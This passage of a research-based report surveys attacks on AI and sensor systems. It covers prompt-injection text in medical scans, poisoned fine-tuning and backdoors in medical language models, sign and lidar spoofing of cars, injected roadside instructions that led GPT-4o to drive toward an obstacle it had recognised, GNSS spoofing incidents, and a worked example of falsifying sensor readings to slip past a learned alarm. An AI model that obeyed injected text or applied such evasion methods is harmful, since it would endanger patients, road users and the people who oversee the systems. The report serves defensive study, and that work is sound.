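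This method only requires the attacker to add text where the model will read it. Unlike the pixel attacks on image classifiers, it requires no calculation or knowledge of the model's parameters. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
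| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the best model missed about one cancer in six, so none of these models was fit to read scans on its own. All 18 images showed cancer, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could also make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

Anyone who looked at the image would notice large, clear text, so the researchers also tried faint and tiny text. This hidden text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as easily as obvious text did. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14 percent of the cancers with faint text, fewer than with no attack, which suggests that chance had a large effect on some of the smaller comparisons.

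An outside clinic that sends images to a hospital could add such text, as could someone who intercepts the files on the way. The scanner signatures described earlier would reveal text added after signing.

Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and check the first copy's answer. This didn't significantly help any of the four models, perhaps because the second copy read the same instruction. Telling the models to behave ethically lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent but had no significant effect on the other three. As with pixel noise, a doctor who examines the image independently is probably a better check.

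### Poisoned fine-tuning

An attacker can also corrupt a medical model before anyone uses it. Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned models on answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary tests. They compared this poisoning attack with giving malicious instructions to an unaltered model.

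The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for patients in a set of real hospital notes.

| Version of GPT-4o | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 1% | 30% |
| Original, with malicious instructions | 6% | 61% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on clean examples | 100% | 1% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned examples | 20% | 60% | 97% |

Fine-tuning on clean data alone raised the share of patients for whom the model recommended an MRI from 30 to 46 percent. The fair baseline for the poisoned model is therefore 46 percent, and the effect of poisoning is still very large against that baseline.

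The newer GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, was easier to corrupt than the older Llama 2 models.

The poisoning barely showed in scores on standard medical exams. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for its clean counterpart. The clearest sign was on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, where the model trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2 percent, compared with 67.7 percent for its clean counterpart. A hospital that relied on overall exam scores could easily have accepted either poisoned model.

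A more specific test would have caught both, because they gave harmful advice about ordinary patients. A hospital could give the model some of its past cases and check the vaccine advice and drug combinations. This test would work less well against a backdoor, in which the model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears in its input. Goh and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived the usual safety training.

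The strongest results required an attacker to control most or all of the fine-tuning examples. The models gave more harmful advice as the share of poisoned examples increased, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached about 75 percent. Someone who slipped a few false records into a hospital's files would have much less influence. A more likely attacker is a dishonest supplier, or someone who uploads a corrupted model to a public site. Goh and colleagues therefore want hospitals to get a record of where a model came from and who has modified it.

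Much less poisoned data may be enough to corrupt a model during its original training. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up only 0.001 percent of the training text, yet the model became more likely to produce harmful medical content. This effect is weaker than reversing most of a model's vaccine advice, but an attacker could attempt it by publishing false articles online, without access to any hospital or AI company.

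Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of tampering inside the models. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples produced unusually large changes to the models' parameters, and shrinking the largest changes sometimes weakened the attack. In Llama 3.3, this cut the success rate of the attack promoting unnecessary X-rays from 100 to 72 percent, but the method was less effective against the attacks that had worked best.

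## Traffic signs: laboratory attacks tried on cars that people can buy

A road sign is easier to tamper with than a medical model's training data, because anyone can walk up to it with a sticker. Many new cars read signs with a camera and a learned model, then show the sign on the dashboard, warn the driver or slow down, depending on the car. Changing the sign to fool the model is an evasion attack. Researchers have reported high success rates for such attacks since 2017, mostly on academic models. On cars that people can buy, the results range from complete failure to almost complete success. They seem to depend partly on whether the attacker wants to hide a real sign or make the car see a false one.

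### Early attacks and the 2019 track test

In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An academic classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames. The classifier did not control the car.

Other researchers doubted that such attacks would matter on the road, because a driver approaches a sign through many distances and angles, and an alteration that works from one viewpoint may fail from the next. Attack designers responded by searching for a single alteration that works well on average over many simulated views:

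$$\max_{\delta} \; \text{average over views } t \text{ of } \; \text{loss}(\theta,\; t(x + \delta),\; y)$$

This is the laboratory test from the start of this report with an added *t*, which stands for a random change in distance, angle or lighting.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) described the first published attack on a car's own sign reader in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They worked for Harman, which supplies car electronics and security. They couldn't inspect the car's model, so they designed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers and hoped that some would also fool the car. They expected fewer than 5 percent to work, so they avoided printing hundreds of useless signs by first showing the candidates to a different classifier through a camera. About 100 passed, and the researchers printed a hand-picked selection at full size.

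They then drove the car past the signs on a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. That figure covers only signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, and it includes an unexpected result in which the car's sign reader froze for about a minute.

Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the altered sign, since ignoring a suspicious sign is a sensible response. An attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit would count the same outcome as a success. Their figure therefore can't be compared directly with the results of later studies that tried to keep signs from being detected.

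### Four cars and 30 combinations

A test of one car on one track can't show whether the attacks work on cars in general. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could stop four commercial car models, which they label C1 to C4, from detecting stop signs and speed-limit signs. According to a UC Irvine press release (2025), the cars came from top-selling brands and the study used the three most representative attack designs.

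Researchers tested 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 percent.

The other two combinations both involved C2's stop-sign function, which failed on every run under two of the six attack versions that the researchers tried on it. These two complete successes out of 30 combinations produce the average of 6.67 percent, but no individual car had a failure rate near that figure.

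The results also come from attacks that researchers had designed against other models, whereas an attacker who owned one of these cars could keep testing new attacks on it until one worked. The study is good evidence that published attacks don't transfer reliably to commercial cars, but it doesn't measure how well these cars would resist attacks designed specifically for them.

UC Irvine says in its press release that the attacks can make nonexistent signs "appear out of nowhere", but the tests on the four commercial cars covered only attacks meant to hide real ones.

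### Spatial memorization

Ningfei Wang and colleagues think that a design they call spatial memorization explains much of the difference between results in the laboratory and on the road. Once a car detects a sign, its software keeps the sign in memory until the car passes the sign's position. The dashboard would still show the sign even if someone covered it a moment after the car detected it. Three of the four cars had this feature.

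Engineers have an ordinary reason to include this feature, because a lorry or a tree often blocks a sign for a moment. It also makes hiding a sign much harder, since the alteration has to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a false sign has to work only once.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that at each moment, an alteration hides a real sign with probability 0.9, and a different picture makes the car detect a false sign with probability 0.1. If the moments are independent, the probabilities for the whole approach are as follows.

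| Moments in the approach | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign seen at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Over ten moments, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of single photographs keeps it hidden throughout with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A false sign that is accepted in just 10% of single photographs is accepted at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. To keep a sign hidden throughout with probability 0.9, the attacker would need a success rate of about 0.99 at each moment.

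The moments in a real approach aren't independent, because the car sees the same printed pattern in the same light throughout. There is a hint of this in the track test, where each successful sign worked on nearly every lap. Strong dependence would bring the results for the whole approach closer to the rates for a single moment.

A manufacturer can also choose how many times the car must detect a sign before accepting it, but no setting protects against both attacks. If the car must detect a sign at two of the ten moments instead of one, the false sign's chance of success falls from 0.65 to 0.26. The chance of hiding a real sign, however, rises from 0.35 to 0.74, because the attack now succeeds even if the car detects the sign once.

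Ningfei Wang and colleagues propose metrics based on the same reasoning. The usual measure is the share of individual images in which an attack fools the model. Their metrics instead estimate whether the attack succeeds against the whole sign-reading system, taking its memory into account. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success at moment *i*, the independent version used in the table becomes:

$$\text{hiding} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \qquad\quad \text{false sign} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

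For the same values of *pᵢ*, the first can never exceed the second. In a car with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is therefore at least as hard as faking one, even if the two attacks seem equally strong when tested on photographs. When the researchers rescored existing attacks with their metrics, some results contradicted claims in earlier papers.

Spatial memorization, in which a car remembers earlier detections, doesn't fully explain the results of the four-car study. C1 lacked it but resisted every attack, perhaps because its model differed too much from the models used to develop the attacks. C2 had it, but its stop-sign function still failed; memorization doesn't help if the car never detects the sign.

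### False signs on production cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack with an easier goal, making a car detect a sign that isn't there. It uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a car misidentifies as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

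The researchers tested it on cars from two leading brands, driving past ten times in each scenario. A 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of the runs. They moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, so that a detection in one run could not carry over into the next.

The tests used real cars and the success rate was very high, but the experimenter in the back seat recorded only what the display showed. Ma and colleagues demonstrated emergency stops only in a simulator, where their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs and three earlier attacks never stopped it. The new picture worked from as far as 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for one of the earlier attacks, and the extra distance gave the simulated car more time to react. On a real motorway, software that compared the sign with a stored map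 could reject a sudden limit of 5 km/h.

The picture works because people and models rely on different features. In a related test, people recognised a stop sign mainly by its word, while the models relied more on its shape and colour. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent saw a real sign in the attack pictures, compared with 90 percent for a genuine sign. Only 41 percent thought the pictures looked like something from daily life, so many passers-by might find them odd without guessing their purpose.

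When the researchers tested defences on an academic model, they found a trade-off between blocking the attack and detecting genuine signs. One defence reduced the attack's success rate to 44 percent, but the model then detected only 4 percent of genuine signs. Another let the model detect 97 percent of genuine signs but left the attack's success rate at 83 percent. A manufacturer would prefer the second, since drivers meet genuine signs every day.

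Much of the other recent work on signs does not include tests on a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested its altered signs as small prints on A4 paper. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence by photographing a real 35 mph sign with printed patches on it. The test used four models and photographs from four distances, and the defence raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

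### Attacks on laser scanners

Most robotaxis use lidar as well as cameras. Lidar is a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times the reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of the road. An attacker can send false pulses that create an imaginary obstacle or drown out the reflections from a real one.

Until recently, researchers had shown this only at walking pace and from a few metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a device that tracks a scanner on an approaching car from 110 metres away. On a private road, they tried to hide a pedestrian from a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The table gives their results at 60 km/h for two commercial scanners. The figures without an attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

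| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox scanner: missed without attack | Livox scanner: missed under attack | Hesai scanner: missed without attack | Hesai scanner: missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The result for the Livox scanner is strong because the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was about 20 metres away, the braking distance at 60 km/h. The Hesai scanner marks its own pulses to distinguish them from those of other lasers, and the attack on it needed a more elaborate method. At 20 to 30 metres, the detection software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the published 50 percent success rate shows no effect at that distance.

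Those tests measured only detection. To see how a self-driving car would respond, the researchers used a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. At 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. At 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The vehicle detected obstacles with a single older scanner, so the crash shows what can happen when a car has no other way to detect them.

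Sato and colleagues did not test any commercial self-driving cars, and they acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own defences. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar. They doubt that adding cameras and radar would fully solve the problem, since researchers have fooled those too. But the attack leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar scan, which software should be able to recognise. Slowing the car when that pattern appears would be a simple precaution.

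Other recent attacks target the car's estimate of its own position, which it gets by matching a laser scan to a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser signals shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 metres in tests on ground vehicles, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places such as city streets, where many landmarks had made it difficult. It also describes a defence that uses motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser can't alter, to make a second estimate of how far the vehicle has moved. A sudden disagreement between the two estimates exposes the attack. False satellite signals pose a similar problem for aircraft and ships.

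*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that an attacker may not need a laser. Ordinary mirrors redirected the lidar's own beams and caused dangerous driving decisions in Autoware. Fooling the camera and the lidar together would be a more serious threat to a car that compares them. So far, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) has only simulated this, by inserting matching false objects into recorded camera and lidar data.

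### Written instructions for driving models

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in camera images and reason about them in words. These models may handle unusual situations better, but they can also treat roadside text as an instruction. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, the same weakness that text hidden in medical images can exploit.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for printed signs that would change such a model's decisions. In tests on recorded street scenes, their signs succeeded in 81.8 percent of attempts against DriveLM, a research driving system. They also put an obstacle in front of their own small robotic vehicle and measured how often its model chose to go forward instead of stopping.

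| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's explanations are more worrying than the percentages. The model detected the obstacle and identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. A better camera wouldn't have helped, because the model had already identified the risk.

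The rates appear to come from photographs taken from the robot's position, so they measure bad decisions, not crashes. The attackers also knew the general instructions that the system gave its model. Plainly worded signs sometimes failed before the researchers optimised them, so a passer-by writing a sign by hand would probably succeed less often.

Drivers have to obey temporary signs and people directing traffic around roadworks, so telling the model to ignore all writing isn't a good solution. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected model that, in edited street scenes, turned because of an arrow on an advertisement but drove past a sign saying that the road was closed. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. A separate braking system that ignores text could still stop the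 car before it hit anything. Neither study tested a commercial car.

### Traffic cones and robotaxis

People who have interfered with robotaxis on public streets have used much simpler methods. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to protest against the expansion of driverless services. The cars stopped, switched on their hazard lights and waited until someone removed the cone. The protesters didn't need to know anything about the model, and the cone was an obvious change to the car's view.

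*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver stops Waymo cars by pulling his Toyota in front of them, then places cones around them and throws eggs. The cars stay where they are because their software treats cones as marking an area they must not enter. Police link the man to about 30 incidents since Waymo began its service in Denver in September 2026, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

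His motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), leases vehicles to a rival ride service. A Waymo representative put the cost at about $2,000, but the district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it found no damage. Stopping a robotaxi this way is cheap and, so far in Denver, carries little legal risk.

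The attack succeeded at the system level because the attacker wanted the cars to stop and they did. But the cars didn't misread the cones, which were real, and a car that meets a cone should usually stay out of the area behind it. A test that counted only misread objects would rate these cars as perfectly robust.

Making the cars less cautious around cones would make them harder to trap, but also more likely to drive into roadworks. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites without any attacker being involved (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

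Stopping is usually safest when a car is unsure, but it can leave a passenger exposed to a threat from someone outside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was helpless inside a Waymo car during an act of vandalism. Remote staff who can see the street could help a car get around a misplaced cone, but they couldn't free one that the Denver man had blocked with his own car unless it had room to back away.

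## Satellite navigation: false signals received by aircraft and ships

Researchers have carried out most of the attacks on cars' cameras and laser scanners so far, but aircraft and ships receive hostile radio signals on ordinary journeys, often enough for airlines and regulators to count them. The signals target satellite navigation receivers, which calculate their position by solving known equations. These receivers contain no learned model, so the attacks are not attacks on AI, though they show how well a working transport system functions when someone tampers with its inputs year after year.

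### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, run by the United States, is the best known of several global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver's clock is much less accurate, and an error of one millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as something else to work out:

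$$\text{measured distance}_i = \text{true distance to satellite}_i + c\,b$$

Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The three position coordinates and *b* make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A fifth provides a check, because all five measurements should fit a single position.

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach a receiver. Jamming masks them with noise, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that give the receiver a false position and sometimes a false time. Pilots usually notice jamming at once. Spoofing may go undetected even by the receiver, according to *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, a briefing by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. With signals from five satellites, a receiver can detect that one is faulty, but it can miss a complete set of counterfeits that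 agree on the same false position.

### What the interference figures count

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the most consistent worldwide figures, which come from data that aircraft record automatically. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also collects incidents that airlines choose to report. IATA (2025) gives a rate for these incidents, and IATA (2026) gives their growth.

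The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), instead lists affected regions of airspace. Aircraft broadcast a score for how precisely they know their position, and EASA looks for places where many scores worsen after a long period of good ones. It also looks for position jumps that would require an impossible speed, a sign of spoofing. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a count that Sweden and five neighbouring countries submitted to ICAO. India's figure, from GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*, covers reports that the regulator requires airlines to make.

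| What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPS losses that aircraft recorded | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 flights, up from 39.9 in 2023 |
| Interference that airlines reported | January 2023 to September 2024 | 0.77 per 1,000 flights |
| Growth in airlines' reports | 2023 to 2025 | jamming up 67%, spoofing up 193% |
| Flights affected around the Baltic | January to April 2025 | nearly 123,000 |
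| Airspace regions on EASA's list | 30 days to 25 November 2026 | 49, ten of them marked for spoofing |
| Cases reported in India | November 2023 to November 2025 | 1,951 |

The recorded rate is more than 50 times the reported one. This ratio is an imprecise measure of under-reporting, because the two programmes cover different airlines and one flight can lose GPS several times. Simon Innocent of Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, gave a similar ratio for spoofing alone in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, but the article gives no source for it.

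More seriously, the recorded rate counts lost signals, so it can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a position. IATA is only now developing a measure for spoofing. The recorded rate barely rose between 2024 and 2025, from 56.1 to 57.1, but that may be less reassuring than it looks. Jamming reports will also become harder to interpret, because EASA now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, though it still wants them to report all spoofing.

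Figures for ships are rougher. GPS World's *RIN report* describes the UK Royal Institute of Navigation's survey of 300 captains and more than 100 specialists, and puts the number of vessels affected at hundreds a day. ICAO and the UN agencies for shipping and telecommunications expressed "grave concern" in a joint statement published by ICAO.

Most of the interference that affects airliners and ships is aimed at other targets. IATA blames mainly armed forces, and Aviation Week describes spoofing as largely meant to misdirect military aircraft and drones. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a slightly lower rate than in 2024, so the growth in interference has not produced an obvious rise in accidents. But coping with stray signals is weak evidence that an airliner would withstand a deliberate attempt to steer it off course, which Innocent thinks airlines should also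 prepare for.

### An airliner off course near Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 from London was descending towards Bacău in Romania. According to the airline's timeline in Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, the first signs of GPS trouble appeared at 23:32 UTC. At 23:45, air traffic controllers told the crew that their radar showed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km) from the position displayed in the cockpit. The instruments still displayed seemingly valid data, and the crew continued.

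BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published the preliminary official account, *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, from a Romanian notification. GPS fault messages appeared several times, but the aircraft still indicated "high accuracy" as it ended up about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that leads to the runway. The terrain alarm sounded while the crew tried to rejoin the beam. They abandoned the approach, climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked the controllers for headings and landed safely at 00:20.

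Dan Air found no permanent fault in the aircraft and blamed spoofing. An airline has an interest in finding an outside cause, and Romania's own investigation was still open when Dan Air published its findings. Dan Air also criticised its own side, citing fatigue, too much trust in GPS, and confirmation bias arising from the aircraft's seemingly normal behaviour. The controllers had spotted the discrepancy ten minutes before the alarm, using radar that did not depend on the aircraft's GPS.

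### False alarms and false tracks

The terrain alarm compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map. If the position is false, the alarm can sound when no mountain is near or fail to sound when one is. BEA lists proximity to the ground among the events at Bacău, so the alarm there may have been genuine, and the crew were right to climb.

Four months earlier, a Boeing 737 freighter had received a "Pull up!" warning at about 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean, after indications that both GPS units had failed. The captain continued to Tel Aviv, according to AeroInside's *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025, double GPS failure* (2025). That decision was easier to justify because the aircraft was over the sea. Crews who hear many false warnings have more reason to doubt a true one, but if they obey every warning, they may climb suddenly into other traffic. EASA asks airlines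 to report such climbs.

Airliners broadcast their GPS position to controllers and other aircraft, so a false position can reach them too. The data link that carries written messages between pilots and controllers also relies on GPS time. Ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). GeoGarage (2026), reposting an account of the Royal Institute of Navigation's report, describes how one corrupted signal can affect a ship's electronic chart, AIS, radar and autopilot together. The institute found that some radios, speed logs and clocks also depend on satellite signals, though they don't need them for their main job.

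Someone can also fake the AIS message itself. A briefing by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describes a false ship that moved realistically on a tanker's display and was meant to force the tanker towards Iranian waters. The crew found no radar echo and saw nothing through binoculars. In another case, charterers rejected a ship because a tracking website wrongly showed it calling at an Iranian port. The crew did not know that someone had faked their track.

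### A ferry that ran aground twice

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) is the clearest official account of a ship following a false position. The ferry Marco Polo ran aground on 22 October 2023, and the false position came from a broken receiver, not an attacker.

At 02:00, as one officer was handing over to another, a GPS receiver failed and several alarms sounded. The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. The crew only acknowledged the alarms, although a switch on the bridge would have selected a second, working receiver.

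The chart then showed the ship drifting two degrees to the right when it was drifting two or three to the left. Over two hours at 17 knots, an error of four or five degrees puts a ship roughly two and a half to three nautical miles off course. The ferry was supposed to pass 0.8 nautical miles east of the island of Hanö, but it passed to the west, in fog, and hit a shoal at 05:13.

The master felt the vibrations, came to the bridge and checked the chart, which showed the ship on its planned route. Eleven minutes later the ship ran aground again and stuck. The chart now showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep, so the master reported a loss of propulsion. A Swedish Maritime Administration rescue centre could see from AIS, which was still sending the true position, that the ship was on a shoal. An operator there told the master this at about 06:30, but he trusted the chart. He realised the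 ship was aground only after a second call, in which the operator asked him to plot the position on paper.

Nobody was hurt, but the ferry spilled a large amount of heavy fuel oil. The investigators blamed the crew's reliance on a single method of navigation and poor procedures after the loss of GPS. One radar had labelled its position "Dead Reckoned" in a different colour, and its picture of the coast was unaffected.

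Spoofing could have removed one of those clues, because AIS would probably have sent the false position too. This appears to have happened to the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS track jumped about and at one point put it some 80 km inland. Tracking companies concluded that false signals caused the grounding, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the owner had not confirmed this. The track is good evidence of interference, but it can't show whether the crew were steering by the false position when they hit the shoal.

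### Defences and their costs

The US military sometimes tests spoofing at White Sands in New Mexico. It surrounds the range with jammers so that civilian aircraft lose satellite positioning instead of being misled by the false signals. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher who has taken part in tests there, describes this practice in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026).

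Jamming has its own dangers. In May 2026 an air ambulance lost GPS in that area on a moonless night. Official notices had warned of the jamming. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, controllers gave the crew headings and asked the military to stop jamming. The crew then said they could see their destination, and controllers cleared them to approach by sight and told the military it could resume jamming. About five minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain between it and the airport, killing all four people on board. The NTSB has not determined a cause.

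Inertial navigation is a better backup. It tracks movement with sensors inside the aircraft that don't rely on radio signals, but its errors grow over time. Many aircraft also combine inertial and satellite data into one position, and EASA lists errors in that combined position as a symptom of spoofing.

Ground beacons give distances and directions without relying on satellites, but countries have to keep paying for them, and the industry had been moving away from them. They can also fail. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* describes how the aircraft encountered jamming over the Red Sea in August 2026 and later received unreliable distances from ground beacons while descending to Réunion. The crew landed by sight, which would have been much harder in fog.

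Consistency checks are easy to run but work only if the sources are independent. In 2022 a bulk carrier with three GPS units came within 200 metres of grounding on the Great Barrier Reef because one unit gave a false position, according to MarineLink's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). Comparing the three units could have exposed that fault, but it would be far less useful against spoofing, since all three could receive the same counterfeit signals. Power grids face a related problem with false measurements that agree with one another.

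Crew procedures combine the independent sources. EASA's July 2026 bulletin added standard wording for pilots and controllers to use about interference (EASA, 2026). The procedures add to the crew's workload, and Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, warns that crews can become absorbed in the technical fault and lose sight of the wider situation. At Bacău and on the ferry, someone outside told the crew the right position, but the crew took time to believe it.

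Satellites can digitally sign their navigation messages to stop attackers from forging them. Europe's Galileo system began offering this authentication as a regular service in 2025. An attacker can still shift the calculated position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late, because the receiver calculates distance from the time a signal arrives. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

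Aircraft will be slow to benefit from any new receiver. Humphreys says certification is so demanding that aircraft receivers are "more than a decade old in technology". EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) gives 2026 or 2027 as the expected date for consultation on a new receiver standard. One planned requirement is that receivers recover once they leave the affected area. Recovery can currently take more than 30 minutes. Until new equipment arrives, the plan relies mainly on procedures and existing beacons.

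### Drones and driverless vehicles

The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a bulletin for pilots and drone operators, warns that interference may cause a drone to lose autonomous navigation, its return-to-home function, obstacle avoidance, and the software boundary that keeps it inside a permitted area. The bulletin doesn't specify which of these use learned models. If a drone's software needs a valid position before it will avoid obstacles, even a perfect vision model won't help when that position is lost. Designers should therefore look for the same needless dependencies that the Royal Institute of Navigation found on ships.

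Cross-checking against an independent sensor is also useful outside satellite navigation. The motion-sensor check in *D-SLAMSpoof*, the study of false laser signals, works on the same principle as inertial backup on an airliner. The "high accuracy" indication at Bacău is also a reason not to rely on a system's own confidence as a check.

The interference rates measure how often receivers lose or misjudge a position, not how often an attack would succeed against a learned model that uses that position. Engineers can calculate exactly how a false signal moves a receiver's position, but they usually have to test a learned model to find out how it reacts. The accident figures come from vehicles with trained people on board, who could look out of the window or ask a controller for a heading. A drone has to fall back on whatever its designers programmed, and many drones, unlike robotaxis, can't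 simply stop.

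## Water treatment: hiding an attack from a learned alarm

Like an aircraft, a water plant depends on sensor readings that someone might falsify. Researchers have proposed learned models that monitor those readings and raise an alarm when they look wrong. An attacker who wants to damage the plant unnoticed then has to avoid triggering the alarm as well as deceive the staff.

### How a plant and its alarm work

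Sensors in a treatment plant measure tank levels, flows, pressure and water chemistry. They send their readings to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps and valves by fixed rules. A PLC might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level. The PLCs pass these readings to a central system, where operators watch the whole plant.

The alarm usually reads the same data as the operators. Developers normally train it only on records of normal operation, because recorded attacks are scarce. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild the readings it receives. It rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. Other designs predict the next readings from recent ones. Either way, software compares the model's values with the real ones:

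$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here *xᵢ* is the reading from sensor *i*, *x̂ᵢ* is the model's value for it, and *n* is the number of sensors. The alarm sounds when the error exceeds a threshold, which developers choose by looking at the errors on normal data.

In this invented example, a model monitors one tank through three readings, all in cubic metres an hour: inflow, outflow and the increase in stored water, which comes from a level sensor. The model has learned that the increase equals inflow minus outflow. It reconstructs any set of readings as the nearest set that obeys this rule, and its alarm threshold is 0.25.

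An attacker is making the tank overfill. The true readings are 6, 3 and 3, which obey the rule, but an operator would see the level rising, so the attacker falsifies some of the readings.

| What the alarm receives | Inflow | Outflow | Increase | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Level falsified to look steady | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Level falsified to show half the increase | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | no |
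| Level and outflow falsified to match | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | no |
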